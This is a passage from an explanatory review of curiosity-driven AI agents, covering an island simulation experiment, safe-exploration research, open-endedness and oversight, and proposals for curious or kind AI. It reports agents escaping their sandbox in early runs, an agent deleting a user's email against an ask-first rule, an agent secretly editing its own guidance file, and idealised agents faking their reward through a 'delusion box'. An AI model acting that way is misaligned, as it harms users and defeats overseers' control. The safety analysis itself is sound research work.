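An agent with a novelty bonus would have had a reason to try to reach the hilltops, since it had never visited them. Eko has no such bonus. Its model picks what to explore based on the notes, so a false note can rule out part of the island. Cloos and colleagues point out that different agents recorded different false beliefs, and suggest letting agents compare notes. This might help with jumping, where 12 agents could correct one, but it might also spread a persuasive mistake to all of them.

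Some mistakes were about causes. One agent concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because its stable shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage, but the simulation contains no air. The agent had compared measurements made under different conditions, and its explanation would have been reasonable in the real world.

### A throw the designers did not know about

The task of throwing a block onto the Spire had a solution that the MIT team hadn't planned. A block thrown straight up at full speed from the ground doesn't get high enough, but it does if the agent throws it while jumping.

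In its sixth hour, Agent 1 worked out why a block thrown upwards during a jump rose higher than one thrown from standing. It had already found that a standing throw reached 19.55 metres. It predicted about 26 metres for a throw during a jump, but measured 32.24. It noted that it couldn't fully explain the difference and checked how high its body and the block rose in an ordinary jump. It then proposed that the block was picking up some of the agent's upward speed.

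If this explanation is right, a block thrown while the agent is *falling* should peak lower than one thrown from standing, even though it starts higher up. If only the release height mattered, the block would peak higher. The agent wrote down the prediction of a lower peak, threw the block 0.35 seconds after jumping and measured a peak of 16.27 metres.

The simulation's code gives the block the velocity

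$$\vec v_{\text{block}} = s\,\hat d + 6\,\hat y + 0.35\,\vec v_{\text{body}}$$

Here $s$ is the chosen throwing speed, up to 10 metres per second, $\hat d$ is the direction of the throw, $\hat y$ points straight up, and $\vec v_{\text{body}}$ is the velocity of the agent's body. A block thrown straight up at full speed leaves at 16 metres per second if the agent is standing still, 19.5 if its body is rising at 10 metres per second, and 12.5 if it is falling at 10. Because height depends on the square of the speed, the block climbs about 49% further when thrown while rising than when thrown from standing, and about 39% less far when thrown while falling.

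Agent 1 got the mechanism right but never measured the 0.35. In the next hour it tried several delays and found that an early release worked best, with a delay of 0.10 seconds giving a peak of 43.95 metres. It called this delay optimal, although it hadn't tested a shorter one. Later it used the rule to predict a peak of about 54 metres from a raised platform, but the actual peak was 62 metres.

Six of the 13 agents found and properly tested the same explanation. One of them considered it in hour 6, dropped it, and confirmed it only in hour 23. None of the 26 Sonnet and Haiku agents found it, but they ran for only ten hours, and just three of the Opus 4.7 agents had found it by then.

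The researchers correctly say that the agents learned something about the island that its designers didn't know. OpenAI's coding assistant Codex had written the island's program from a general description and added the last term of the formula without being asked. A person who read the program closely would have found the term, but the agents had no access to the program and had to discover the rule by experiment.

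In this episode, the agent also comes close to meeting Amayuelas and colleagues' strict definition of a curious agent. It predicted what its action would do, chose the action to test that prediction, corrected its explanation, and kept the result in a file that survived the next reset. But Eko's design doesn't require it to score its predictions, and agent 12 shows that it often doesn't.

### Free play or just practice?

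The fresh copies in the later tests had never been on the island, so the comparison shows only that 30 hours of experience with written notes are usually better than none. It doesn't show that free play is better than other ways to spend those hours.

To test that, researchers could give a second group the same 30 hours with instructions to practise building towers, and a third group the same time with instructions to prepare for unknown tests. If the first group did worse than the second on towers but better on everything else, that would be good evidence that play is useful. The third group may well do best of all. Agent 9 spent about half its time laying patterns on the ground, which probably taught it little that it needed for the tests.

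The tests also suited what the agents had been doing, because all four tasks consist of climbing, stacking and throwing, and the island offers little else to do. Part of the experienced agents' advantage may have come from knowing the controls. One fresh copy had to learn during its hour that the Place command does not work without a rotation, and a better manual could have included this.

The same fresh copy shows that an agent can explore usefully in the middle of an assigned task. It built two towers, correctly noted that twelve cubes were not enough for a third, and declared the goal met. Then it explored the rest of the island. After moving the rock, it noticed a cube that hadn't been there before, guessed where it had come from, and threw the rock several more times to check. It ended with at least five towers, one of which it had rebuilt after the rock knocked it over.

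An agent can also learn about an unfamiliar island quickly by playing a scored game. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests how well language-model agents learn over repeated attempts at the same game. In one of its games, Castaway, the player must escape an island of seven places while coping with hunger and dangers such as falling rocks and a night trap. Each agent plays five times and can use what it learned in earlier attempts. Scores are scaled so that the best human result is 100.

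GPT-6 Astra reached 100 in every trial, on average in its fourth or fifth game. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.4 on average and needed fewer than three games to reach its best score. Its average over all games was 70.6, compared with 54.8 for the best human player. These models are newer than Opus 4.7 and played on a different island, so we can't tell from the results whether Eko would have learned more with a score to aim for. The results do show that an agent with a goal can also learn the rules of a strange place by trying things out.

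Cloos said in an interview with ČT24 that Eko learned in 30 hours what would take agents trained by reinforcement learning thousands of years of experience. The difference in time spent on the island may well be that large, but the comparison leaves out the enormous amount of text that Opus 4.7 had already learned from. Eko arrived knowing what a tower is, how thrown objects move and how to write a program. An agent trained from scratch, like the curious agents in Crafter, has to discover all of this.

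The MIT team estimates that all the runs in the paper cost a total of about $8,000 in model usage fees. The agents' notes are readable, so a person can check or correct what an agent has learned. But the files grew steadily, and the agents rarely deleted anything. Since every prompt includes all the facts and techniques in full, an agent that ran for a year would need some way to decide which ones to discard.

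### Other agents without a task

Earlier language-model agents had also chosen some of their own activities, usually with more help than Eko had. Cloos and colleagues mention Voyager, which explored the game Minecraft by repeatedly prompting a language model for a suitable next task and saved the programs that worked. They consider *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, from 2025, closest to their own design because its agent also kept its memory in files. But that agent had no body, and its instructions included a separate step for inventing tasks. Eko had no instructions to invent tasks, make things or play.

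Stefan Szeider's *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) tested six models from four companies, running each three times with a lasting memory but no task and no world to move around in. The agents fell into three patterns. Some carried out long projects, some ran tests on themselves to investigate their own thinking, and others wrote about what kind of thing they were. The pattern depended heavily on the model, and some models followed the same one in every run.

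Many of those agents had nothing else available and focused on themselves. The agents on the island had cubes and mostly stacked them. What an agent does without a task therefore depends on its surroundings as well as its model, and a result from one environment may not hold in another. The MIT team varied the model, persona and system prompt but always used the same small island. An island with different objects, or a second agent to talk to, could produce quite different behaviour.

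*BuilderBench* (2025), from Princeton, separates free exploration from testing more formally. An agent controls a simulated robot hand and a set of blocks, and practises without outside reward or instruction. It must then build structures it has never seen, chosen from more than 40 that require some understanding of physics, mathematics and long-term planning. The learning algorithms tested in the paper struggled with many of these structures. Because the structures stay the same across studies, researchers could use them to compare an agent that practised freely with one that spent the same number of hours on assigned exercises.

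## Preventing harm during exploration

The Eko agent that threw its ring into the sea got it back at the next hourly reset. Outside a simulation, few mistakes are reversed automatically, and an agent that learns by trying cannot know beforehand which untried actions are irreversible.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a simple choice called "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two buttons. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell in advance which is which. No algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the first press can't be undone.

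A curiosity objective can make this worse. A novelty bonus is largest for states the agent has never reached, including any permanent disaster it has so far avoided. Rewarding information gain causes a similar problem. If the two buttons are equally likely to be the good one, pressing either yields one bit of information, so an agent rewarded for learning will press one even if it could leave both alone.

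Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the issue by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from any mistake.

### Why an agent that must try everything comes to harm

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without that assumption. Their main theorem is about agents with a guarantee called strong asymptotic optimality. In every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of such an agent's policy must approach the best value available from its current position:

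$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before step $t$. The guarantee is weak in one respect, because an agent stuck in a trap satisfies it if the agent can do no better there. But the guarantee must hold in every computable environment.

The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that brings nearly maximal reward forever. The central step is to show that the agent must try everything:

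1. Suppose the agent has endless opportunities to jump off a certain roof but does so only five times.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the sixth jump, after which every reward is the maximum.
3. The agent never jumps a sixth time, so its experience is the same in both worlds and it behaves the same way in both.
4. In the second world it therefore keeps passing up perfect reward, which breaks the guarantee.

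By the same argument, the agent must try every finite plan that a computer could carry out, and must do so infinitely often in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If a plan has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, that limit is about 0.7% after 500 attempts, and it keeps falling towards zero.

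So the agent either destroys itself or reaches a point where it no longer has any recognizable opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer come to harm. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to become optimal on average over time.

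The theorem shows that a guarantee of becoming optimal in every computable world is undesirable in a dangerous environment. It doesn't imply that a curious robot will wreck itself, because it doesn't specify how long destruction takes, and methods such as ICM and random network distillation have no such guarantee.

An agent that weighs the possible losses from exploring may reasonably stop. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with one action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that might start to give a reward of 1 at some unknown time. If the second action has given no reward at step 100, the agent puts the chance that it ever will at about 1%. The expected loss from another try is then greater than the expected gain, so the agent has good reason to stop, even though it may miss higher rewards.

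### Leaving the dangerous experiments to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, which could be a person or a program known to be safe. Mentee estimates how much it would learn if the mentor acted for a while, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. It therefore uses expected information gain to decide when to ask for help, not which actions to try itself. The researchers prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero.

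The test used a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. Falling into one brought a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into a trap. Mentee collected more reward than those agents and more than its mentor, and it handed control to the mentor in only 6.7% of steps.

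Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts for itself, it maximises expected reward, and its actions could still lead to a disaster that its world model fails to predict.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent collects its world models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.

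Suppose an agent can take a known action worth 0.5 or pull an unfamiliar lever. It has two models of the lever. Pulling it is worth 0.9 under the first model, which has a probability of 90%, and 0.1 under the second, which has a probability of 10%. The average is 0.82, so an ordinary agent pulls the lever. A 95% pessimistic agent must consider both models, and it leaves the lever alone because the worst case is 0.1. An 80% pessimistic agent ignores the second model and pulls the lever.

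This agent also has a mentor, since pessimism gives it little reason to try anything new. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an event of a given class unless the mentor has caused one first. Designers don't have to describe the disasters they want to avoid. However, nobody can carry out the calculation in general, because it requires tracking a vast number of possible worlds.

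Access to a mentor doesn't always make exploration safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm must either keep asking forever or face near-certain catastrophe. An algorithm can avoid both if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds the assumption that an agent can transfer knowledge between similar states. It proves that the agent can then approach its mentor's level of reward while asking for help less and less often, even if it can't reset and there are infinitely many possible states. But the guarantee improves very slowly. If ten numbers describe a state, the agent must run about four million times as long to halve the bound on its average shortfall, ignoring smaller factors. Real agents may learn much faster than the bound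 suggests, but the bound alone offers little assurance of safety to people near a robot.

### Putting a limit on expected harm

Constrained learning gives harm a number of its own, called the cost, and keeps it separate from the reward. The agent solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward, $J_c$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the limit. For a curious agent, $J_r$ can be an intrinsic reward.

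Suppose a robot is testing a long series of unfamiliar glass jars. It can do one experiment on each, and each broken jar counts as 1 unit of harm.

| Experiment | Information gain | Chance of breaking the jar |
|---|---|---|
| Tap it | 0.2 bits | 1% |
| Drop it a short way | 1 bit | 10% |

A robot rewarded only for information drops every jar. A designer could subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward for each breakage, but the robot would still drop every jar if $\lambda$ were below about 8.9 and would drop none if it were above. With a limit of 0.04 expected breakages per jar, the best policy is to drop one jar in three and tap the rest, which gains 0.47 bits per jar on average.

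The policy meets the limit even though every drop carries a 10% risk. If the designer required the risk to stay below 4% in *each* trial, the robot could never drop a jar and would gain only 0.2 bits each time. Small risks also accumulate over repeated trials, so a hundred taps have a 63% chance of breaking at least one jar, and a hundred trials under the mixed policy have a 98% chance. That may be acceptable for jars, but not if a single failure would destroy the robot or injure someone.

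An average also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome is. A 4% chance of breaking one jar has the same expected damage as a one-in-a-million chance of an accident as bad as breaking 40,000 jars.

A stricter alternative is a fixed rule that permits or forbids each action in each state, as in *Guardian* (2025). The policy may choose only permitted actions, no matter how much reward a forbidden one would bring. This guarantees the safety of each action, but only against dangers that the rule's designer foresaw.

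### Exploring within the limit

Most methods for constrained learning meet the limit only once training is over. ETH Zurich has produced several that try to meet it during training as well. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, combine curiosity about how the world works with pessimism about harm. The agent learns a set of plausible world models and works in two stages:

1. It explores without a task. Its intrinsic reward is its uncertainty about what will happen next, but it may use only policies whose expected cost stays within the limit under the *worst* plausible model.
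2. After a fixed number of episodes, it maximises the task reward under the same restriction.

Curiosity can increase the number of policies an agent can safely use. At first, the agent knows too little to rule out harm from many policies that are in fact harmless. As it learns, the worst model it still considers plausible predicts less harm, so it can classify more policies as safe. An agent that only pursued its task might never collect the data it needs to reach the best safe policy.

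The team proves that ActSafe stays within the limit in every episode with high probability. The proof requires at least one policy known to be safe from the start, an environment that responds smoothly to small changes in action, and reliable estimates of the agent's uncertainty. It also takes the cost function as given, so it doesn't cover harms the designers left out.

In two simple simulations, one with a pendulum and one with a pole on a cart, ActSafe incurred no safety penalties over ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on its average prediction and an explorer with no safety limit both incurred penalties. ActSafe's caution led to a lower task score than either of the others.

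The researchers then tested ActSafe on simulated robots that see through a camera. They set a safety limit of 25 units per episode of 1,000 steps, where a unit might stand for one collision. ActSafe broke this limit much less than earlier methods did. In three further tasks with sparse rewards, it far outperformed an agent without curiosity and exceeded the limit only once, in a task that required reaching a goal.

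That record leaves out the first 200,000 steps of training, when the robot gathered data without a penalty for harm. The researchers also estimated costs by averaging over 50 episodes, so a single bad episode might not show up as a violation. The proof doesn't strictly cover these robots, because their neural networks only approximate the worst case and the researchers had to choose the degree of pessimism by hand.

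*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The agent, SOOPER, tries actions of its own, but before each one it adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total exceeds the limit, the cautious policy takes over, as it would with a limit of 10, a cost so far of 4 and an estimate of 7.

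SOOPER does its riskier experiments inside its learned world model. An imagined attempt ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would earn from there as its final reward. The agent therefore learns to avoid these takeovers when it can safely earn more.

SOOPER stayed within its safety limits in all five simulated tasks in which the cautious policy came from a slightly different simulation. It also learned on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the safety limit throughout.

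Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, check each policy against many sampled world models and require it to meet a slightly tightened safety limit in every one. They also make curiosity a constraint, so the designer has no bonus to tune. The agent pursues the task but must pass through situations whose total uncertainty reaches a set minimum. If the best policy for the task already does this, no extra exploration is needed. Their method kept a real race car within its safety limit in three runs, while a version that checked only the average prediction scored worse on the same safety measure.

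The cost in that last test was the energy the car lost in collisions with tyres. Such mild harm is right for an experiment, but the test doesn't show how the methods would cope with rare and severe accidents. The methods in both race-car papers limit only the expected total cost. Both papers list learning without resets and guarantees for particular states as open problems.

### Containment and safe playgrounds

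All these methods need some prior knowledge of what is safe, whether it comes from a mentor, a rule or a cautious policy. Containment instead limits what the agent's actions can affect. In a simulation, breaking a jar does no real damage. A sandbox restricts which files, programs and networks the agent can reach, a reset undoes its changes, and a recording lets people find out what happened.

The Eko experiment used all four. Each agent ran in a sandbox with its own view of the file system and no network connection except to the island. In early runs without the sandbox, Cloos and colleagues saw agents go beyond the world intended for them. The software also recorded the island in enough detail to replay any moment. Nobody intervened during a run, so the team could use the recordings to find a problem afterwards but not to stop it. This was acceptable only because the sandbox already limited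 the damage an agent could do.

Cloos and colleagues argue that agents that play, like children, need purpose-built playgrounds. They think an agent should explore freely where the setting allows it and follow instructions strictly elsewhere. For example, a car on the road or a robot in a factory should not improvise. They also think an agent needs more monitoring and containment the more freedom it has during play.

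Cohen and colleagues similarly compare exploration to childhood. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she might break an arm but not her neck. By the time she leaves home, she should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

An environment in which no loss lasts long can teach an agent dangerous habits. For an Eko agent, walking off the edge of the island was a useful way to reappear inside the ring, but an agent controlling a real robot would destroy the robot by doing the same. Plaut and colleagues also object to relying on training in controlled settings, because a sufficiently general agent will eventually meet situations that its training did not include, and models often behave unpredictably in them.

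A designer can reduce this risk by making some losses in the playground permanent, or by treating what the agent learned there as a starting point that still needs checking. SOOPER's race car used the second approach, starting with a cautious policy that came from a simulator. On the real track, the car explored beyond that policy only while its pessimistic estimate of the cost stayed below the limit. But the safety proof requires the cautious policy to be safe on the real track too, which a simulator alone can't establish.

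## Goals and human oversight when a system directs its own learning

A sandbox or a limit on expected harm restricts what a curious agent can do, but the agent may still pursue aims its designers never considered. People then have to judge whether its behaviour is acceptable, perhaps without having seen anything like it before.

### Creativity and control

Most machine learning is directed search, in which a designer defines a measure of success and an algorithm looks for whatever scores highest. In open-ended search, the designer instead sets up conditions where many new things may appear, such as a simulated world where programs copy themselves and compete. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) describe a tension between creativity and control. The less a designer specifies what to find, the more the search can discover and the harder its results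 are to predict.

Researchers have compared two hypothetical societies trying to invent the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they can share with each other. The first society will probably discover more, but its discoveries may include new weapons. The second can suppress the weapons, but may never invent the technology.

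A designer's wishes can get lost between three levels:

- **The ideal objective** is what the designer really wants, including that nobody gets hurt.
- **The explicit incentives** are what the algorithm actually rewards. In directed search they usually translate the objective directly, such as accuracy for a program that labels pictures. In open-ended search they are closer to a guess about what will lead to good results.
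- **The agent incentives** are the drives that a trained agent acquires because they helped it earn reward during training.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to understand kitchens, and so rewards it for finding new things. In the training kitchens, most new things are behind closed doors, so the robot acquires a drive to open doors. In a real home, it keeps opening the oven and the front door even after it has seen what is behind them, which gives it neither novelty nor a better understanding of kitchens.

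Researchers have often observed the gap between the first two levels, as when surprise-seeking agents watched static. To illustrate the gap between the second and third levels, Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution, treating it as if its ideal objective were to produce beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, and it gave people drives, such as hunger and sexual desire, that helped them do both in ancestral conditions. Today these drives don't always have that effect, since people use birth control, and in rich countries more people die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

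AI safety researchers usually treat this kind of divergence as a failure. Ecoffet and colleagues think it can also be desirable, because love, justice and intellectual life would disappear if people only tried to have as many descendants as possible. That is a fair point about people, but it offers little reassurance to AI designers. We approve of humanity's departure from evolution's incentives because we judge it by values that it helped to produce. A machine that outgrew its designers' incentives might approve of the result just as strongly, even if its designers did not.

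The evidence is mixed on whether people can steer an open-ended process. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, which shows that people can sometimes reshape what evolution has made. But the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose measuring predictability directly by running a search for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random choices to see how far they diverge. The MIT island experiment did something similar from a common starting point, and its agents diverged widely. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest a benchmark in which a search must find a set of desirable things without ever producing anything on a forbidden list. They offer few confident recommendations because so little research existed when they wrote.

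### Why a safety check can expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that a system that keeps changing needs a different kind of safety testing. They borrow their definition of an open-ended system from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a series of artifacts, which might be designs, programs or new versions of an agent. An observer who has seen the first $t$ artifacts tries to predict artifact $T$, with an average error of $\ell(t,T)$. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

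$$\textbf{Novelty: } \text{for every } T>t \text{ there is a later } T' \text{ with } \ell(t,T') > \ell(t,T)$$

$$\textbf{Learnability: } \ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T) \text{ whenever } t<t'<T$$

Suppose an engineer has seen ten aircraft designs from a system that directs its own learning, and she tries to predict later ones. Her prediction error is 2 for the next design and 5 for the fiftieth, so the fiftieth is more novel to her. After she has studied 40 designs, her error for the fiftieth falls to 3, so she has learned something about how the system works.

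Television static fails the first condition, because an observer soon learns the odds and the prediction error stops rising. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of pattern fails the second, because earlier patterns don't help an observer predict the next. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. The aircraft designs would not be open-ended for a mouse, which can't learn from them.

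Sheth and colleagues add a measure of harm, $h$. The estimated risk of a future artifact is its expected harm, given what the observer knows at time $t$:

$$R_t(A_{T}) = \mathbb{E}\big[h(A_{T}) \mid M_t\big]$$

Here $A_T$ is the artifact and $M_t$ is the observer's state of knowledge. An artifact is acceptable if its risk is at most a threshold $\epsilon$. A safety check fails to carry over when a later artifact exceeds the threshold that an earlier one met. For example, an inspector might estimate a risk of 0.1% for the next chemical a system designs and 3% for one it will design a year later. If the threshold is 1%, approving the first should not count as approving the second.

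This definition describes a way for safety checks to fail, but does not prove that they will. A program that invented new chess problems forever could meet both conditions without harming anyone. The paper also gives a parallel formula for alignment with human values, and acknowledges that novelty and learnability alone do not guarantee alignment.

The risk formula also leaves out the most worrying case, in which the inspector estimates a low risk for the later chemical and is wrong. Both estimates use what the inspector knows at time $t$, so the formula covers only dangers that the inspector would already see by calculating the second one.

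One of the paper's smaller steps wrongly assumes that a higher average error always means a lower average probability. Suppose an observer gives one artifact a probability of 0.3, and gives another either 0.9 or 0.01 with equal chance. Under the usual logarithmic measure, the second has a higher average error but also a higher average probability, 0.455. This mistake matters little because the definition already requires later artifacts to be harder to predict.

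### What has actually gone wrong

Sheth and colleagues cite two anecdotes about OpenClaw, a software agent that can act on a user's accounts and files. A news report described an agent that began deleting a user's email. The user had told it to ask before acting, but the agent lost that instruction when its software shortened the conversation to save space. The user could not stop it remotely. A web post described another agent that scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own SOUL.md file. The resulting change in its behaviour went unnoticed for two weeks.

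These incidents are worrying but weak evidence about open-ended systems. The first agent lost a rule while carrying out an ordinary task. A program outside the model that blocked unconfirmed deletions would probably have prevented the damage, however inventive the agent was.

The second incident is closer to the paper's concern because the agent changed a file that guided its later behaviour. A similar mechanism is much better documented in the Eko agent that acted on its own false note about jumping. That note only made the agent explore less, but a note that removed a safety rule could persist in the same way.

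The paper proposes four kinds of remedy. Lightweight automatic monitors could screen everything and pass suspicious cases to people or more capable systems. Constraints could keep exploration close to behaviour that is known to be safe, or limit how much each artifact may differ from the last. Developers could also update a system's alignment training as it changes, and repeat safety tests throughout its life.

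A limit on each change does not limit the total change, though. If each version may differ from the last by one unit, the hundredth can be 99 units from the first. Keeping the system within a fixed distance of known safe behaviour avoids this, but the system will eventually run out of new things to do. Someone must then decide whether to widen the safe region, which requires the same difficult judgement about unfamiliar behaviour. Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that evolve along with the system, but people would have to check those too. Sheth's team presents these ideas as research directions rather than complete solutions.

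They also claim, without proof, that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. A faster and more accurate automatic test could improve safety without reducing speed or novelty, so the trade-off may apply only to a system that already uses the best available tools.

Hughes and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, are more hopeful. They argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, because it will need to discover things that aren't in its training data. They also think that some of what makes such a system safe also makes it useful. If a system's products become too complicated for people to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for human observers. A good system should therefore explain its discoveries and draw attention to the important ones.

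The definition gives designers a useful target but does not restrain the system. When people can no longer understand an AI's work, it stops being open-ended for them, but it can continue to act and may still be open-ended for another machine with a larger memory. People can also use a discovery they understand to do harm. Hughes and colleagues recognise these dangers and want safety research to proceed alongside open-endedness research. Sheth and colleagues want the risks addressed before anyone deploys such systems widely.

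### Would a curious AI want to keep people around?

The designers in these papers mostly use curiosity or novelty as a means to something else. In July 2023 Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. His new company, xAI, would build a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe. In a talk reported by Fortune (2023), he said such an AI would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is more interesting than its absence. He also said the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system were probably less interesting than humanity, even combined.

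Jürgen Schmidhuber has long argued in talks and interviews that advanced AIs will be curious scientists, fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them, and therefore inclined to protect both, at least until they understand them. That inclination may not last beyond that point, because his own formula rewards an agent only while its model is improving.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit ..." A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also find simulations a more efficient way to study people, or lose interest in people once it had learned enough about them.

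Musk did not give a formula for curiosity, but we can try the ones researchers use:

| What the AI seeks | Why it might keep people | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | People are hard to predict | Static is harder |
| Novelty | People keep creating new situations | A disaster would also be new |
| Information gain | It has much to learn about people | It learns enough, or finds a better subject |
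| Empowerment | People can help it do more | People can also get in its way |

None of these objectives gives any weight to what happens to people. Suppose an AI gains 100 bits of information a day from studying living people in the first year, and that rate halves each year. If the same land and energy could support physics experiments that yield a steady 10 bits a day, the experiments would be more informative from the fifth year on. These figures are invented, but Musk's argument holds only if people remain more interesting to the AI than anything else it could do with the resources they need.

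An AI that values information has a reason not to destroy something it has not yet studied, but only as long as it expects to learn more from the original than from a copy.

Alexander's second objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the kind of curiosity they want. An AI rewarded for exploring ruins and distant moons might learn to want complete knowledge of where every atom in the solar system is. Both kinds of curiosity would lead it to explore during training. But once it was powerful enough, it could get that complete knowledge by emptying the solar system, which would leave nothing to be uncertain about.

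*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises two objections to Musk's later emphasis on truth. It argues that happy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths, and that developers cannot give an AI exactly the desires they intend. As evidence for the second claim, it cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. That episode shows that instructions can have unexpected results, but it doesn't test what an AI with curiosity as its final goal would do.

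Musk's prediction and the disasters his critics describe are conjecture, since no such AI exists. However, the critics need only show that a curious AI could have reasons to harm people, while Musk's plan depends on the AI always having a stronger reason to protect them. Alexander recommends building AIs that follow orders instead. People can tell an obedient AI to stop if it experiments with curiosity and starts to do harm, but an AI whose final goal is curiosity may have no reason to obey.

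### Adding kindness

Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, proposes giving AI systems kindness as a second intrinsic motivation. He worries that developers will train a model to seek knowledge or power and then use human approval to train it to appear considerate. The second stage of training might change what the model says without changing its goals. He gives no experimental evidence that this has happened in a curiosity-driven model.

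He defines kindness as the motivation to maximise another individual's reward. Since the model cannot observe that reward, his algorithm estimates it during a conversation:

1. The model answers a person's message.
2. It writes the reply it expects the person to give.
3. The algorithm swaps the names, so that the model takes the person's place.
4. It calculates the reward the model would have received in that position and trains the model to increase it.

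The method assumes that the same things reward the person and the model. If the model's intrinsic reward is for surprise, it will treat surprising someone as kind, even when that person would prefer quiet. Hewson acknowledges that this assumption is a major limitation. He also notes that the algorithm accounts only for the person in the conversation, so it could help that person be cruel to someone else.

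Because the same model writes both sides of the conversation, training could also teach it to make the imagined person's reply sound more pleased without making its own answer more helpful. Hewson has not run the algorithm, so we don't know how often this would happen.

### Which agents would deceive themselves?

An agent that can control its own observations may find it easier to create the appearance of success than to succeed. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this in 2011 with an imaginary device called the delusion box. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to change it. They considered four idealised agents, each of which weighs every computable environment that fits its experience:

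- **The reward-seeking agent** programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step.
- **The goal-seeking agent** programs it to show observations that count as reaching the goal.
- **The prediction-seeking agent**, which wants its predictions to be correct, programs it to show something easy to predict.
- **The knowledge-seeking agent** wants to rule out as many possible environments as it can, so it mostly leaves the box alone.

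For the first agent, the temptation depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Let $p$ be that probability and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth more than $p$. Leaving it alone is worth less than $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

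If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, this happens once it is more than about 67% sure the box exists.

To see why the knowledge-seeking agent resists, suppose there are 16 possible environments, each containing a box. If each real observation rules out half of those remaining, only two are left after three observations. If the agent instead programs the box to show three pictures it chose, it would see the same pictures in all 16 environments, so it rules out none of them.

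Ring and Orseau argue only that the agent will not use the box *consistently*. Their argument applies to an ideal version of the agent that already knows the true environment when it chooses its actions, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They describe most of their results as statements with supporting arguments rather than theorems. No real computer could run the agents.

The environments are also deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same observations. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that seeking surprising observations is equivalent to seeking information in such environments. The two differ when there is noise, and an agent that seeks surprise could spend its time watching static without ever falsifying an observation.

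An accurate view of the world does not make an agent safe either. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), knowledge-seeking agents eventually become as good as possible at gathering information in every deterministic world that a computer could simulate, but this guarantee does not limit what they destroy in the process.

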